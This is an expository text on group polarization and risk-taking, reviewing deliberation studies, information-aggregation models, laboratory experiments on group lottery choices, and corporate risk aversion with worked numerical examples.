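Polarization seems less likely in organized public deliberation. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two online events that covered 32 countries, with 6,342 people in the first and 1,529 in the second. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups with an automated moderator and put questions to experts. Their opinions spread out on some issues and converged on others. Opinions in a control group, whose members only answered the survey twice, consistently converged.

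Goyal and colleagues also looked at whether people kept the same order relative to one another, as they would if everyone became bolder by the same amount. Deliberation changed this order more than answering the survey twice did on 97% of the questions at the first event and 93% at the second. The average can therefore stay the same despite a lot of persuasion in both directions. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues of 80 papers on deliberation and polarization, about half of which found an increase in polarization and half a decrease.

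Goyal and colleagues used a language model to code 6,232 statements in transcripts from 116 groups at a third event. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and even people who had not spoken on the topic moved, though slightly less. The link between voiced support and movement was stronger where speakers justified their views well, but not where they offered more new information. Persuasive arguments theory, which emphasises novelty, does not easily explain this pattern. However, the data are observational, so they don't show that better justifications caused the larger shifts.

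*The law of group polarization revisited* (2026) tests the theory more directly, using transcripts from an online deliberation among young adults in the United States. Under the theory, groups with a lopsided membership should produce lopsided arguments and then polarize. Across 453 combinations of group and issue, a group's composition predicted neither how lopsided its arguments were nor whether it polarized.

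These results do not overturn the laboratory findings, because the organizers of these events set out to present both sides. Lindell cites several studies suggesting that such deliberation can reduce polarization. A board that chooses new directors for their similar outlook, and hears only from executives who want its approval, more closely resembles the like-minded groups in the laboratory.

### Unequal influence

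Groups can also shift without anybody hearing a new argument or trying to outdo the others. Friedkin, in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, argues that shifts are a common result of some members having more influence than others. Suppose three members would require a 3, 5 and 7 in 10 chance of success, an average of 5. The first is a respected expert, and during the discussion everyone comes to give that person's opinion a weight of 0.6 and each of the others' a weight of 0.2. They agree on

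0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.2.

The group has made a risky shift. If the expert had been the most cautious member instead, the group would have agreed on 5.8, a cautious shift. The simple average of the members' starting positions is the wrong benchmark for such a group because its members don't have equal influence.

Unequal influence explains why groups depart from their average, but it leads to polarization only if members with extreme views tend to have more influence. Zajonc et al. mention an early theory of this kind, in which people who like risk are more persuasive, though that would account only for risky shifts. Turner and Smaldino, in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization*, propose that extremists are harder to persuade. If two members start at +1 on some scale and a third starts at +4, their average is +2. If the first two keep moving part of the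 way towards the others while the third never moves, all three eventually end up at +4. The same process works for stubborn caution, and it doesn't require anyone to want to be extreme.

The group with the expert agreed on 4.2. No member started with that figure, but it lies within the range of their starting positions, as any weighted average does. Unequal influence therefore can't explain how a jury can award more than any of its members first proposed.

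### When an extreme decision is the right one

Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, shows that good reasoning can require polarization, which psychologists have often treated as a defect in how groups think. In his model, all the members want the same thing, but each has different evidence. Each makes a recommendation based on their own evidence, and then the group pools all the evidence and makes the best decision it can.

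Suppose a project gains $1 million if it succeeds and loses $9 million if it fails. A risk-neutral company should go ahead only if the chance of success is above 90%. Before anyone investigates, success and failure are equally likely. Three analysts then study the project separately, each with a method that gives the right answer 70% of the time. All three methods point to success. Each analyst knows only their own result, so each puts the chance of success at 70%. At those odds the project would lose $2 million on average, so each recommends rejecting it.

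If their errors are independent, the group should be much more confident. Sobel gives the general formula. With a prior probability π(θ) for each possible state of the world θ, and with member i holding the belief q_i(θ), the group's belief is

q(θ) = π(θ) Π_i [q_i(θ)/π(θ)] / Σ_ω π(ω) Π_i [q_i(ω)/π(ω)].

Here Π_i denotes the product over all members, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. When there are two states that are initially equally likely, the formula multiplies the members' odds. Each analyst's odds are 7 to 3, so the group's are 343 to 27, or about 93%. At that probability the project gains about $270,000 on average, so the group should accept it even though every member recommended rejecting it.

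| Analysts whose result is favourable | Probability if the project would succeed | Probability if it would fail | Group's confidence in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 93% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 18.9% | 70% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 34.3% | 7% |

Pooling can just as easily make a group more cautious than all its members. Suppose a different project gains $4 million or loses $1 million, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above 20%. All three analysts get an unfavourable result. Each puts the chance at 30% and recommends going ahead, but after pooling their results they should put it at 7% and reject the project.

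A single analyst's confidence is always either 30% or 70%, while the group's can reach 7% or 93%. Better information moves beliefs further from where they began, so decisions that respond to those beliefs also vary more. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation* (Roux and Sobel, 2015) identifies conditions under which this holds for rational groups in general. In Sobel's example, a risk-averse investor puts only a little money into a promising but risky asset because the evidence is limited. A group with enough evidence that the asset's average return is high may reasonably invest much more without being any more willing to take risks.

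The Pareto principle is therefore a poor rule for groups that pool information. The principle also failed in the duel described earlier, where beliefs conflicted, but here the members' beliefs agree completely and their unanimous recommendation is still wrong.

Sobel proves the stronger result that, when members' evidence may be correlated, almost any group decision could be the right one given suitable evidence, whatever the members recommend. One of his examples works like a bet that two coins match, where each of two people has seen one coin. Each alone puts the chance at 50%, but together they know the answer. Someone who sees only the members' recommendations and the group's decision therefore can't conclude that the group has reasoned badly.

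It is less clear that this explains the original experiments. Everyone who answered the question about Mr. A had read the same paragraph. Sobel notes that they must have interpreted it differently, and treats those interpretations as separate pieces of evidence. That seems fair for a respondent who knows how easily engineers find work, but strained for one who just finds the new job exciting. Brauer and colleagues' findings on repetition are also hard to reconcile with a purely rational account, because people learn nothing about a question by restating their own opinion.

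### Counting the same evidence twice

The rise from 70% to 93% depends on the three results being independent. If all three analysts had used the same consultant's report, they would share one piece of evidence, and the group's confidence should stay at 70%. A group that counted their agreement as three separate confirmations would accept a project that loses $2 million on average. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

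Partial overlap lowers the correct level of confidence nearly as much as complete overlap. If there is a 50% chance that all three analysts rely on the same source and a 50% chance that they work independently, three favourable results would occur 52.2% of the time if the project would succeed and 16.4% if it would fail. The correct level of confidence is then only 76%.

The members' starting point also matters. If everyone thought success was 60% likely before seeing any evidence, an analyst who now reports 70% has learned less than one who moved to 70% from 50%. The formula then gives the group 85% confidence, short of the 90% it needs. If all three had started at 70% and learned nothing, the group should stay at 70%, even though they all agree. In practice, a chair can ask members for their estimates, what those estimates are based on, and what they would have said without that evidence.

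Discussion makes this mistake easy, because two members may repeat a third's argument in slightly different words. Brauer and colleagues found that views became more extreme when members repeated one another's arguments. This is what one would expect if people counted repetition as extra support, although they may also just have enjoyed hearing others agree with them. The same mistake can also make groups too cautious. Three directors who have all read the same alarming article may together reject a project that each would rightly have approved alone on the same evidence.

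### Changed beliefs and changed tastes

After a discussion, a group may accept a gamble because its members now think the odds are better, because they now think failure would be less painful, or because they have become more willing to take risks. Only the last is a change in risk attitude, and we can't tell from the choice alone which of these has happened.

The decision maker from earlier, who has a risk tolerance of $1,000, values an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at about $380. Suppose she is considering a venture that pays $1,000 if it succeeds, and at first she thinks its chance of success is 50%. After a discussion she values it at $488. Her risk tolerance may have risen tenfold, to $10,000. But she would give the same figure if her tolerance had not changed and she now thought the chance of success was 61%.

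An experimenter can find out whether her beliefs or her taste for risk changed by asking her to value a coin toss for the same $1,000 before and after the discussion. Nothing anyone said about the venture could affect the odds of a coin toss. If she still values the toss at $380, her beliefs have changed, and if she now values it at $488, her taste for risk has changed. The choice-dilemma questionnaire only partly separates the two. It states the odds, so respondents can't change their opinion of them, but they can still change their minds about what success and failure would be like.

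Another approach is to measure beliefs directly. Goodman, in *Risky Decisions by Individuals and Groups*, gave people three separate tasks: answering choice dilemmas, betting their own money, and judging how strongly some evidence favoured one possibility over another. The evidence task has correct answers, given by Bayes' rule, so it can show whether a group has become more accurate or only more confident. If groups shift on the bets but judge the evidence as individuals do, the shift is unlikely to come from better or worse estimates of the odds.

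A change in taste for risk should also carry over to gambles the group never discussed. If a board becomes bolder about a factory after a long meeting but stays as cautious as before about an unrelated acquisition, its members have probably changed their beliefs about the factory rather than their taste for risk.

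## Experiments on human groups choosing under risk

People who answered the choice-dilemma questionnaire advised imaginary characters and bore none of the consequences. In later experiments, subjects earn money from the gambles they choose. They usually choose once alone and once with a few others, and each member earns as much from the group's choice as from the same choice made alone. These groups can't become bolder by splitting a loss among more people, as a syndicate can, so any difference between group and individual choices must come from how members combine or change their views.

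### How a list of lotteries measures risk aversion

Many of these experiments use a list of paired lotteries that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Morone, Nemore and Temerario (2017), in *Individual and group preferences over risk*, gave a version of it to 300 students in Spain. The safer lottery pays 50 or 40 tokens and the riskier one pays 96.25 or 2.50, with ten tokens worth a euro. Both lotteries have the same chance of paying their higher prize, which rises by ten percentage points from each row to the next. These are the middle rows:

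| Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of safer lottery | Expected value of riskier lottery | Relative risk aversion of someone who switches here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44 | 40.0 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 50% | 45 | 49.4 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 60% | 46 | 58.8 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 70% | 47 | 68.1 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 80% | 48 | 77.5 | 0.68 to 0.97 |

A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery through the 40% row and the riskier one from the 50% row on. A more cautious person switches later. The last column is based on a utility of y^(1−r)/(1−r) for a prize of y, where r is relative risk aversion. The two lotteries have the same expected utility at r = 0.41 in the 60% row and at r = 0.68 in the 70% row, so someone who first takes the riskier lottery at 70% must have an r between those values. The method fails for people who switch back and forth, as 10% of these students did repeatedly.

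A group's choices yield an r in the same way. Suppose three members would switch at 50%, 70% and 80%, and they vote by majority on each row. The riskier lottery first gets two votes at 70%, so the group switches where its median member does. The group looks slightly more cautious than the members' average switching point of 67% would suggest, although it has only adopted the median member's attitude.

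### Following the middle member

In *Group versus individual decision-making*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2009) tested whether real groups behave like this. They put 85 people into groups of five at a Harvard laboratory and gave them a similar list. Some groups voted by raising their hands, while others talked freely and decided however they liked. In both conditions, the group's choice matched the median member's private choice 96% of the time.

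That figure slightly overstates the theory's success, because in many rows almost everyone agreed. The groups that voted departed from their median member's choice in only two rows near the middle of the list, but there they departed in 5 of 36 decisions, four times towards the safer option. When groups could talk, the members one place either side of the median also had some influence, while the most extreme members had little.

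Majority rule exaggerates whichever way most people lean, so a group that follows its median member can appear to have shifted its attitude toward risk. Someone comparing individuals with groups would report a cautious shift on a choice where 70% of people prefer the safer lottery and a risky shift on one where only 30% do, even though nobody has changed their mind. Ambrus and colleagues found that whenever at least 60% of individuals preferred one lottery, an even larger share of groups chose it.

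*From individual decisions to team decisions under risk* (Melesse, 2023) lists a 2008 experiment by Baker, Laury and Williams among those in which groups took less risk than individuals. But in an experiment published the same year by Shupp and Williams, groups were more cautious than individuals when the risk was high and bolder when it was low. Majority voting may explain why some shifts depend on the odds. Most people refuse a gamble with poor odds and accept one with good odds, so a majority vote would push groups in these directions.

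The same effect should be stronger in larger groups. Morone and colleagues sorted their students' private answers into groups of different sizes and worked out how each group would have voted. The students were very slightly risk seeking on average, with an r of −0.02. For groups, r was 0.02 with three members, −0.04 with five, −0.10 with 15 and −0.13 with 25. Only the groups of 25 clearly differed from individuals, and even their r is within the range for someone who switches where a risk-neutral person would. The groups never met, so the result shows only how majority rule combines private answers.

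### Separating the vote from the discussion

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, tried to measure the effects of procedure and communication separately. They divided 156 students in Rotterdam into 52 groups of three. All the students chose alone in the first and third rounds. In the second round, members of 13 groups again chose alone, 21 groups decided by majority after talking, and 18 had to agree unanimously after talking or earn nothing.

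Some of the tasks were pairs of choices like Allais's. In one, students first chose between a sure €8 and a gamble with a 20% chance of €25, a 60% chance of €8 and a 20% chance of nothing. They then chose between a 40% chance of €8 and a 20% chance of €25. The table shows how often, in these tasks, students in the unanimity condition took the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The second column shows the result of applying majority rule to their first private choices.

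| | Alone, before | Majority vote on paper | Actual group | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer both times | 15.7% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 16.7% |
| Riskier both times | 31.5% | 31.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% |

The groups took much more risk, but the change disappeared once members chose alone again. Baillon and colleagues conclude that the shift came mainly from the voting procedure. The first row supports them, since a vote on paper removes most of the doubly safe choices without discussion. The second row does not, because the paper vote leaves the doubly risky choices at 32%, while the real groups reached 63%. Practice probably explains part of this gap, since paper votes among students who always chose alone rose from 29% to 41%. The rest of the gap is not statistically significant, but an experiment with 18 groups could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have voted differently because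 they were in a group, for example to conform or to avoid earning nothing. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no groups that voted in silence.

Discussion had a much clearer effect on a task with a right answer. In each pair, one lottery offered at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given sum or more, but the display made this hard to see. In the majority condition, members initially chose the better lottery 43% of the time in private, and applying majority rule to those choices without discussion would have selected it 42% of the time. After discussion, groups chose it 64% of the time, and members chose it 62% of the time when they were alone again. The improvement came from groups in which somebody had pointed out why one lottery was better. People seem to learn from each other how to avoid a hidden mistake more readily than they adopt each other's risk attitudes.

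Majority rule can also make a group less consistent than most of its members. In an example from Baillon and colleagues, 30% of people take the safer option in both of two linked choices, 30% take the riskier option in both, and 40% take the safer option first and the riskier one second, a pattern that violates expected utility theory. If random groups of three vote by majority, 57% of them show this inconsistent pattern. At least one member of each such group must show it too, because any two majorities of the same group share a member. So a group must vote on more than two choices to produce a pattern that none of its members has.

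### Who gives way

Most of this evidence comes from students, but Melesse's experiment involved 532 Ethiopian farmers, nearly all of them men. Each received about twice the average local daily income and could invest any part of it in an asset that was equally likely to double or halve, which on average returned 1.25 times the amount invested. The farmers first invested alone, then agreed on an investment with an anonymous partner through messages carried by the experimenters.

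The pairs invested more than their members had on average. More than half of the pairs failed to agree on the first proposal, and in those pairs the more cautious partner was more willing to concede. The bolder farmers were also better educated, which added to their influence. The more partners differed in their willingness to take risks, the further their joint decision was from their average. But the pairs' decisions were not more extreme than those of individuals, and Melesse interprets them as the result of bargaining in which the bolder partner had more power.

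*Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?* (Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt, 2025) reports an experiment in a German university canteen in which group composition also mattered. The 492 participants chose alone and in groups of three that had to reach a consensus face to face. The six options ranged from a sure €4 per person (option 1) to an even chance of €9 or €1 (option 6). Individuals chose 3.48 on average and groups 3.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 57% of groups chose exactly what their median member had chosen.

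Groups with at least two men chose 0.29 of a step more risk than their members' average, while groups with at least two women chose 0.07 of a step less. Men took more risk than women when alone, but that doesn't explain the shift, because each group is compared with its own members' private choices. Influential members may explain some of it, since the people whom others saw as driving the decision in male-majority groups tended to be bolder than the rest. The evidence for the shift is fairly weak, because the difference from the median member was not statistically significant.

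In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs studied how people compromise when choosing under risk. Players chose among nine boxes, where higher-numbered boxes offered larger rewards but more danger from a cartoon predator. They played 120 rounds alone and 60 with a stranger. In the paired rounds, each player chose separately, and the game moved both to the box midway between their choices. According to Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, a player who expected a bold partner could choose a safer box to pull the midpoint back, or could move towards the partner's choice. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, the study's preprint, reports that people in both samples, of 250 and 514, tended to compromise, and that how much they compromised depended on whether their partner did too.

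The bolder partner moved further than the more cautious one, but the pairs took about as much risk as individuals. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that people chose box 4.94 on average when alone and 4.85 when making their own choices in pairs. The pairs' shared position averaged 5.06, probably because the game rounded half-boxes up, since a midpoint should otherwise have the same average as the two choices behind it. The shared positions varied less than individual choices, with a standard deviation of 0.93 against 1.36, which is close to the 0.96 expected from averaging the choices of two unrelated people.

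Players also divided the credit or blame after each round. They claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, and the players with the largest gap between the two compromised least. This gives some support to the idea that people in groups feel less responsible when things go wrong. But it didn't lead to noticeably more risk-taking, contrary to what the theory of diffusion of responsibility would predict.

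### Groups facing losses

Small lotteries leave out much of what real committees discuss. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne, used foreign-policy scenarios instead. It examined three tendencies that researchers have linked to support for military force: valuing a proposal less if an adversary made it, reading harmful acts as deliberate, and seeking risk when facing losses. Someone with the third tendency would rather take an even chance of losing 200 soldiers or none than lose 100 for certain, even if they would refuse a similar gamble over gains.

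Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments that compared the biases of individuals with those of groups of equals and groups with a leader. Neither kind of group was significantly less biased than individuals. So a cabinet may gamble to avoid a loss simply because its members would each do so alone.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the result to the war in Ukraine, suggesting that Vladimir Putin might accept more military risk because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that group deliberation would be unlikely to prevent this. The experiments support the narrower claim that talking to others does not reliably remove an appetite for risk. They are weaker evidence about advisers who could lose their careers or freedom by disagreeing, and who might not deliberate openly.

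### Why the results conflict

Differences in the decision rule may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Morone and Temerario (2015), in *Eliciting Preferences Over Risk*, compared two earlier experiments on groups of three. Harrison and colleagues used majority rule and found almost no gap, with an average r of 0.57 for individuals and 0.59 for groups. Zhang and Casari required unanimity and found that groups took more risk than individuals and were closer to risk neutral. Morone and Temerario gave both sets of lotteries to 300 students and found no significant gap under either rule. On the first set, individuals chose the safer lottery 40.0% of the time, groups that voted by majority on paper 40.5%, and groups that talked until they agreed 40.4%.

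They suspect that a penalty caused the shift in Zhang and Casari's experiment, where groups that failed to agree in three attempts earned nothing. Holding out then becomes a gamble, and the most cautious member has the most reason to give way. The unanimous groups in Baillon and colleagues' experiment faced a similar penalty and also moved sharply towards risk. But both experiments differed from the replication in other ways too. For example, Zhang and Casari's groups typed messages for two minutes at a time, while Morone and Temerario's talked face to face without a time limit. A penalty also isn't necessary for the bolder side to win, since cautious farmers tended to concede in Melesse's experiment, where failure to agree would have led to an average of the proposals.

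| Experiment | Group size | How the group decided | Compared with individuals' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambrus and colleagues | 5 | Public vote, or free discussion | Safer or riskier, following the majority |
| Baillon and colleagues | 3 | Discussion, then majority or unanimity | Riskier, most clearly under unanimity |
| Morone and colleagues | 3 to 25 | Majority vote on paper | Slightly riskier in the largest groups |
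| Morone and Temerario | 3 | Majority on paper, or unanimity after discussion | No significant difference |
| Melesse | 2 | Unanimity through relayed messages | Riskier |
| Lima de Miranda and colleagues | 3 | Consensus face to face | No overall difference; riskier with a male majority |
| Deng and colleagues | 2 | Midpoint of separate choices | Almost no difference |

Some risky shifts may be corrections of poor choices. In *Better together?*, pairs chose the safe option less often than individuals did, but they also chose the option with the higher expected value more often, and this second effect was about twice as large. Someone who turns down a good gamble because they misjudged its value looks risk averse, so a pair can appear more willing to take risks simply because one partner calculates the value correctly.

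The type of task does not fully explain why studies disagree. *Higher-order risk preferences in social settings* reviews studies of people who choose alone but whose choice also affects someone else's pay. Sutter found that this responsibility made people take more risk in an investment task, while Füllbrunn and Luhan used the same task with a different design and found that it made them more cautious. Three studies that used Holt and Laury's method found no significant effect. Small details of an experiment can therefore reverse the result, so a single study showing a shift in either direction is weak evidence about groups in general.

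The stakes were also small. Nobody in the German canteen could win more than €9 from a lottery, and the students in Morone and colleagues' experiment earned about €5 on average. The Ethiopian farmers had the most at stake relative to their incomes, and their pairs did take more risk, but one experiment can't show whether larger stakes widen the gap. Rabin's result suggests that choices over a few euros are a poor guide to how a board would treat a gamble that could ruin its company.

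None of the seven experiments in the table shows that groups typically fall outside the range of their members' attitudes. In the German experiment, groups with a male majority still took less risk on average than their boldest member. Ambrus and colleagues' groups departed from their median member in 19 of 510 choices, so at most 4% of the groups' choices can have been ones that no member had made alone. A majority vote on paper or a midpoint can't fall outside the range of the choices that go into it.

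Pairs of lotteries are a poor way to look for such groups, though. If each lottery is preferred by at least one member, the group's choice will always match some member's private choice. The test can detect such a group only when all its members individually chose one lottery and the group chose the other. The mock juries described earlier had far more room to go outside the range of their members' individual judgments, because they could name any sum of money.

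## How firms turn managers' choices into a company's risk level

In the lottery experiments, every member of a group decided on the same gamble. Managers in a company usually decide on different projects, and their choices together determine the company's risk. If nobody checks that combined risk, the company can end up far more cautious or far bolder than its managers or owners would want.

### Judging projects one at a time

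The economist Richard Thaler asked the division heads of a print-media company to each imagine an investment with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. According to Enterprise Garage's *Micro-scale vs. Macro-scale Innovation Evaluations*, which retells the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving*, only three of the 23 executives would have taken it, although the chief executive wanted all 23 investments.

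Each investment gains $0.5 million on average, so all 23 together gain $11.5 million. If they are independent, the company loses money only if seven or fewer succeed, because eight successes earn $16 million and 15 failures cost $15 million. The chance of that is

Σ C(23, j) / 2²³, summed from j = 0 to j = 7,

or about 4.7%. With only three investments, the expected gain is $1.5 million, and the chance of an overall loss is 12.5%. The executives' caution would therefore cost the company $10 million of expected profit and make it more likely to lose money.

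Narrow framing means judging each risk as if it were the only one. It is especially harmful for people who are loss averse, who give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Suppose an executive counts losses two and a half times as heavily as gains, and an investment is equally likely to gain $2 million or lose $1 million. It scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25, so she declines it. Two such investments, if independent, have a 25% chance of gaining $4 million, a 50% chance of gaining $1 million and a 25% chance of losing $2 million. Together they score 1 + 0.5 − 1.25 = +0.25, so she would accept the pair. But if each executive in a company sees only one investment, nobody considers the pair.

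People also misjudge the risk of gambles presented as a package. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, describe an experiment by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi that offered students a package of 150 independent gambles. The package paid $6 on average and had a 1 in 300 chance of losing money, but only 49% accepted it. The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. When the experimenters showed students a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted.

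A bundle of gambles is not automatically safer than its parts, however. The economist Paul Samuelson reported in 1963 that a colleague had refused a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but would have accepted 100 such tosses. The 100 tosses gain $5,000 on average and have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money (Rabin and Bazerman's figure of 1 in 700 is too high). Samuelson still thought the colleague was inconsistent. He proved that someone who maximizes expected utility should refuse the 100 tosses if they would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth they might reach during the series, because each extra toss adds risk as well as expected gain.

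The same is true of Thaler's investments. A person with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $1 million values one of them at −$355,000, and would pay $8.2 million to avoid bearing all 23 alone. But that person values a 1/23 share of all 23 together at $451,000. Companies benefit from pooling because they divide the total among many owners, as a syndicate does, or because they have reserves that are large compared with any one project.

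Rabin and Bazerman conclude that the colleague's mistake was refusing the single toss. Over a lifetime, people face thousands of small risks, and companies face even more. They recommend that managers start from risk neutrality and depart from it only for a good reason.

### How cautious managers are

In February 2011, McKinsey asked more than 1,500 executives from 90 countries about a $100 million investment that might return $400 million over three years or lose everything. A risk-neutral manager would accept up to a 75% chance of loss, because a 25% chance of $400 million has an expected value of $100 million. *Your Company Is Too Risk-Averse* (Lovallo, Koller, Uhlaner and Kahneman, 2020) reports that the executives would tolerate only an 18% chance of loss, according to Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* At those odds, the expected gains are nearly 14 times the expected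 losses.

McKinsey's *A bias against investment?* also reports that the answers hardly changed when the investment was only $10 million. This is more revealing than the 18% figure, because a company that could not afford to lose $100 million might easily afford to lose $10 million. But the question was hypothetical, and McKinsey sells advice on how companies should invest. Some executives may also have distrusted the stated odds because they had seen too many hopeful forecasts.

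Lovallo and colleagues also estimate a "risk aversion tax", the value a company loses when its managers don't make the choices its chief executive would favour. They put it at 32% for one client. A single client is weak evidence, and the calculation assumes the chief executive's attitude to risk is the right one.

Differences between managers can be costly too. Rabin and Bazerman describe two decisions, which two managers in the same company could make. The first manager passes up a sure profit of $70 million for an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The second declines an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. The company is left with an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. If both had chosen the other way, the company would have had an even chance of $64 million or $80 million.

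No one would knowingly pick the worse of these. In a similar problem, Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker found that nobody chose the inferior combination when they could compare the totals directly, although most people in an earlier study had chosen it when they decided on each part separately. A cautious legal department therefore doesn't make up for a reckless sales team. The company gives up profit because of the legal department's caution and still bears the risks the sales team takes.

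### Who pays for a failure

Better arithmetic might not have changed the executives' answers. In Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017), Thaler recalls asking one of them why he had declined (he remembers 22 executives there, not 23). The executive replied that success might earn him a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, while failure could get him fired. Refusing may have been rational for him, because he had only one result to depend on, while the company could pool all 23.

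Hindsight makes this worse. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes chief executives who approve a risky project and, after it fails, wrongly remember having disliked it from the start. He suggests writing down the goals and assumptions when everyone approves the project, so that a later reviewer can tell a bad decision from bad luck.

Another remedy is to judge managers on many projects at once. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* describes an oil and gas company that bases executives' rewards on as many as 20 wells. If each well were like one of Thaler's investments, an executive judged on a single well would have a 50% chance of showing a loss, while an executive judged on 20 independent wells would have about a 6% chance. Grouping the wells gives executives some of the protection that the company already gets from having many projects.

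Contracts that protect a decision maker from large losses can encourage risk-taking. Rabin and Bazerman describe an insurer that has paid another company to cover any part of a claim above $5 million. A jury would award $6 million on average, and the claimant offers to settle for $5 million. The first insurer may prefer a trial, where it can't lose more than $5 million and might lose less. The two insurers together would do better to settle.

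### When caution is right after all

The 4.7% figure depends on the investments being independent and on the odds being correct. The table shows what happens to all 23 if either assumption fails.

| The 23 investments | Expected total | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 50% chance of success | +$11.5 million | 4.7% |
| Half the time independent, half the time all succeed or fail together | +$11.5 million | 27% |
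| Always succeed or fail together | +$11.5 million | 50% |
| Independent, but the true chance of success is 30% | −$2.3 million | 62% |

If all 23 investments succeed or fail together, they amount to one gamble that gains $46 million or loses $23 million. A print-media company, for example, might well make 23 investments that all depend on the same advertising market. The same framing question arises when a group of AI agents each judge one project.

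A single project can also be large enough to sink the firm. Rabin and Bazerman accept some caution about such projects, though they note that shareholders who own many companies might still prefer risk neutrality. Employees have more reason to object to risk neutrality here because they can't spread their jobs across many firms. McKinsey suggests that a company treat an investment as small, and decide on it risk-neutrally, if it is below 5–10% of the total investment budget. This rule is sensible only if the company also checks whether its small investments share the same risk.

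The last row of the table matters because forecasts are often too hopeful. Thaler mentions a survey in which the median person starting a business put the chance of success at 90%, and a third put it at 100%. He puts the true figure at about 40–50%. Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace excessive caution and excessive optimism to the same habit of treating each problem as unique. Managers worry too much about risk when they ignore their other projects, and expect too much success when they ignore how similar projects turned out. The two errors partly cancel, so a company that corrects its managers' caution but not their forecasts could make worse decisions.

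### Targets and survival

Managers can also take more or less risk depending on how well they are doing. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared decision theory with how executives think about risk. They concluded that managers give little attention to probability estimates, distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling, and are strongly influenced by performance targets.

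In 1992 March and Shapira modeled the last idea. In their model, a manager watches one of two reference points, a target or the point at which the organization would fail. She takes more risk the further she is above or below the point she is watching.

Suppose a company has $10 million in reserves, fails if they reach zero, and has a target of $16 million. For simplicity, its projects gain nothing on average and their results follow a normal distribution. A manager focused on survival picks projects whose standard deviation is half the reserves, so that only an unusually bad result would ruin the company. A manager focused on the target picks projects whose standard deviation equals the gap between the reserves and the target, so that a fairly good result would close it. The table shows what each manager does if the reserves then fall to $4 million.

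| Manager's focus | Standard deviation with $10 million in reserves | With $4 million in reserves | Chance of ruin with $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | $5 million | $2 million | 2% |
| Target | $6 million | $12 million | 37% |

The same bad news makes one manager more cautious and the other bolder. If one person reacts both ways on different days, her choices fit no fixed level of risk tolerance.

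In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) predicted that poor results would make large firms take more risk and small firms take less. They reasoned that managers focus on whichever is closer, their performance target or the point of failure, and that a large firm is further from failure because it has more resources to fall back on. They tested this on 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, using investment in factories as the measure of risk because shipyards are expensive, hard to sell and exposed to sharp swings in demand.

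When return on equity fell further below a firm's own past standard, the smallest shipbuilders bought less machinery and the largest bought more. The estimates imply that after a fall of ten percentage points, a firm the size of Naikai (538 employees) would buy about 7% less machinery, and one the size of Mitsubishi (78,104 employees) about 31% more. On a broader measure of expansion, small firms again cut back, but large firms' response depended on how Audia and Greve measured performance. Falling behind other shipbuilders had no clear effect.

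The pattern remained after Audia and Greve allowed for cash flow, so a lack of money in small firms probably doesn't explain it. But 11 firms in one industry are a small sample, and investment in factories is not direct evidence of what managers were watching. Ross's *Aspirations or survival* (2021) provides more direct evidence from four randomized studies. In the first, people who focused on a target chose the risky option more often when they were below it than when above it. *Variable risk preferences in new firm growth and survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) also found that risk preferences changed with firm age and size among 14,760 new professional-services firms.

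A bonus can produce much the same behaviour even if a manager's attention never shifts. Suppose a manager gets a bonus only if her division earns at least $10 million. She would turn down a sure $9 million for a 30% chance of $10 million and a 70% chance of $2 million, although the gamble averages only $4.4 million. She would also take a sure $10 million over an even chance of $9 million or $20 million, although that gamble averages $14.5 million. Head office can therefore change the company's risk level by moving a target, perhaps without meaning to.

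### Competing with other managers

A target can also be a rival's result. Investors tend to put more money into the funds with the best recent returns, and fund companies earn fees on the money they manage. The manager of a fund that is behind halfway through the year therefore has a reason to take more risk. Suppose the fund trails a rival by five percentage points, and both have the same expected return for the rest of the year. If the difference in their later returns has a standard deviation of five points, the trailing fund has a 16% chance of finishing ahead. If its manager makes more unusual bets and doubles the standard deviation to ten points, the chance rises to 31%.

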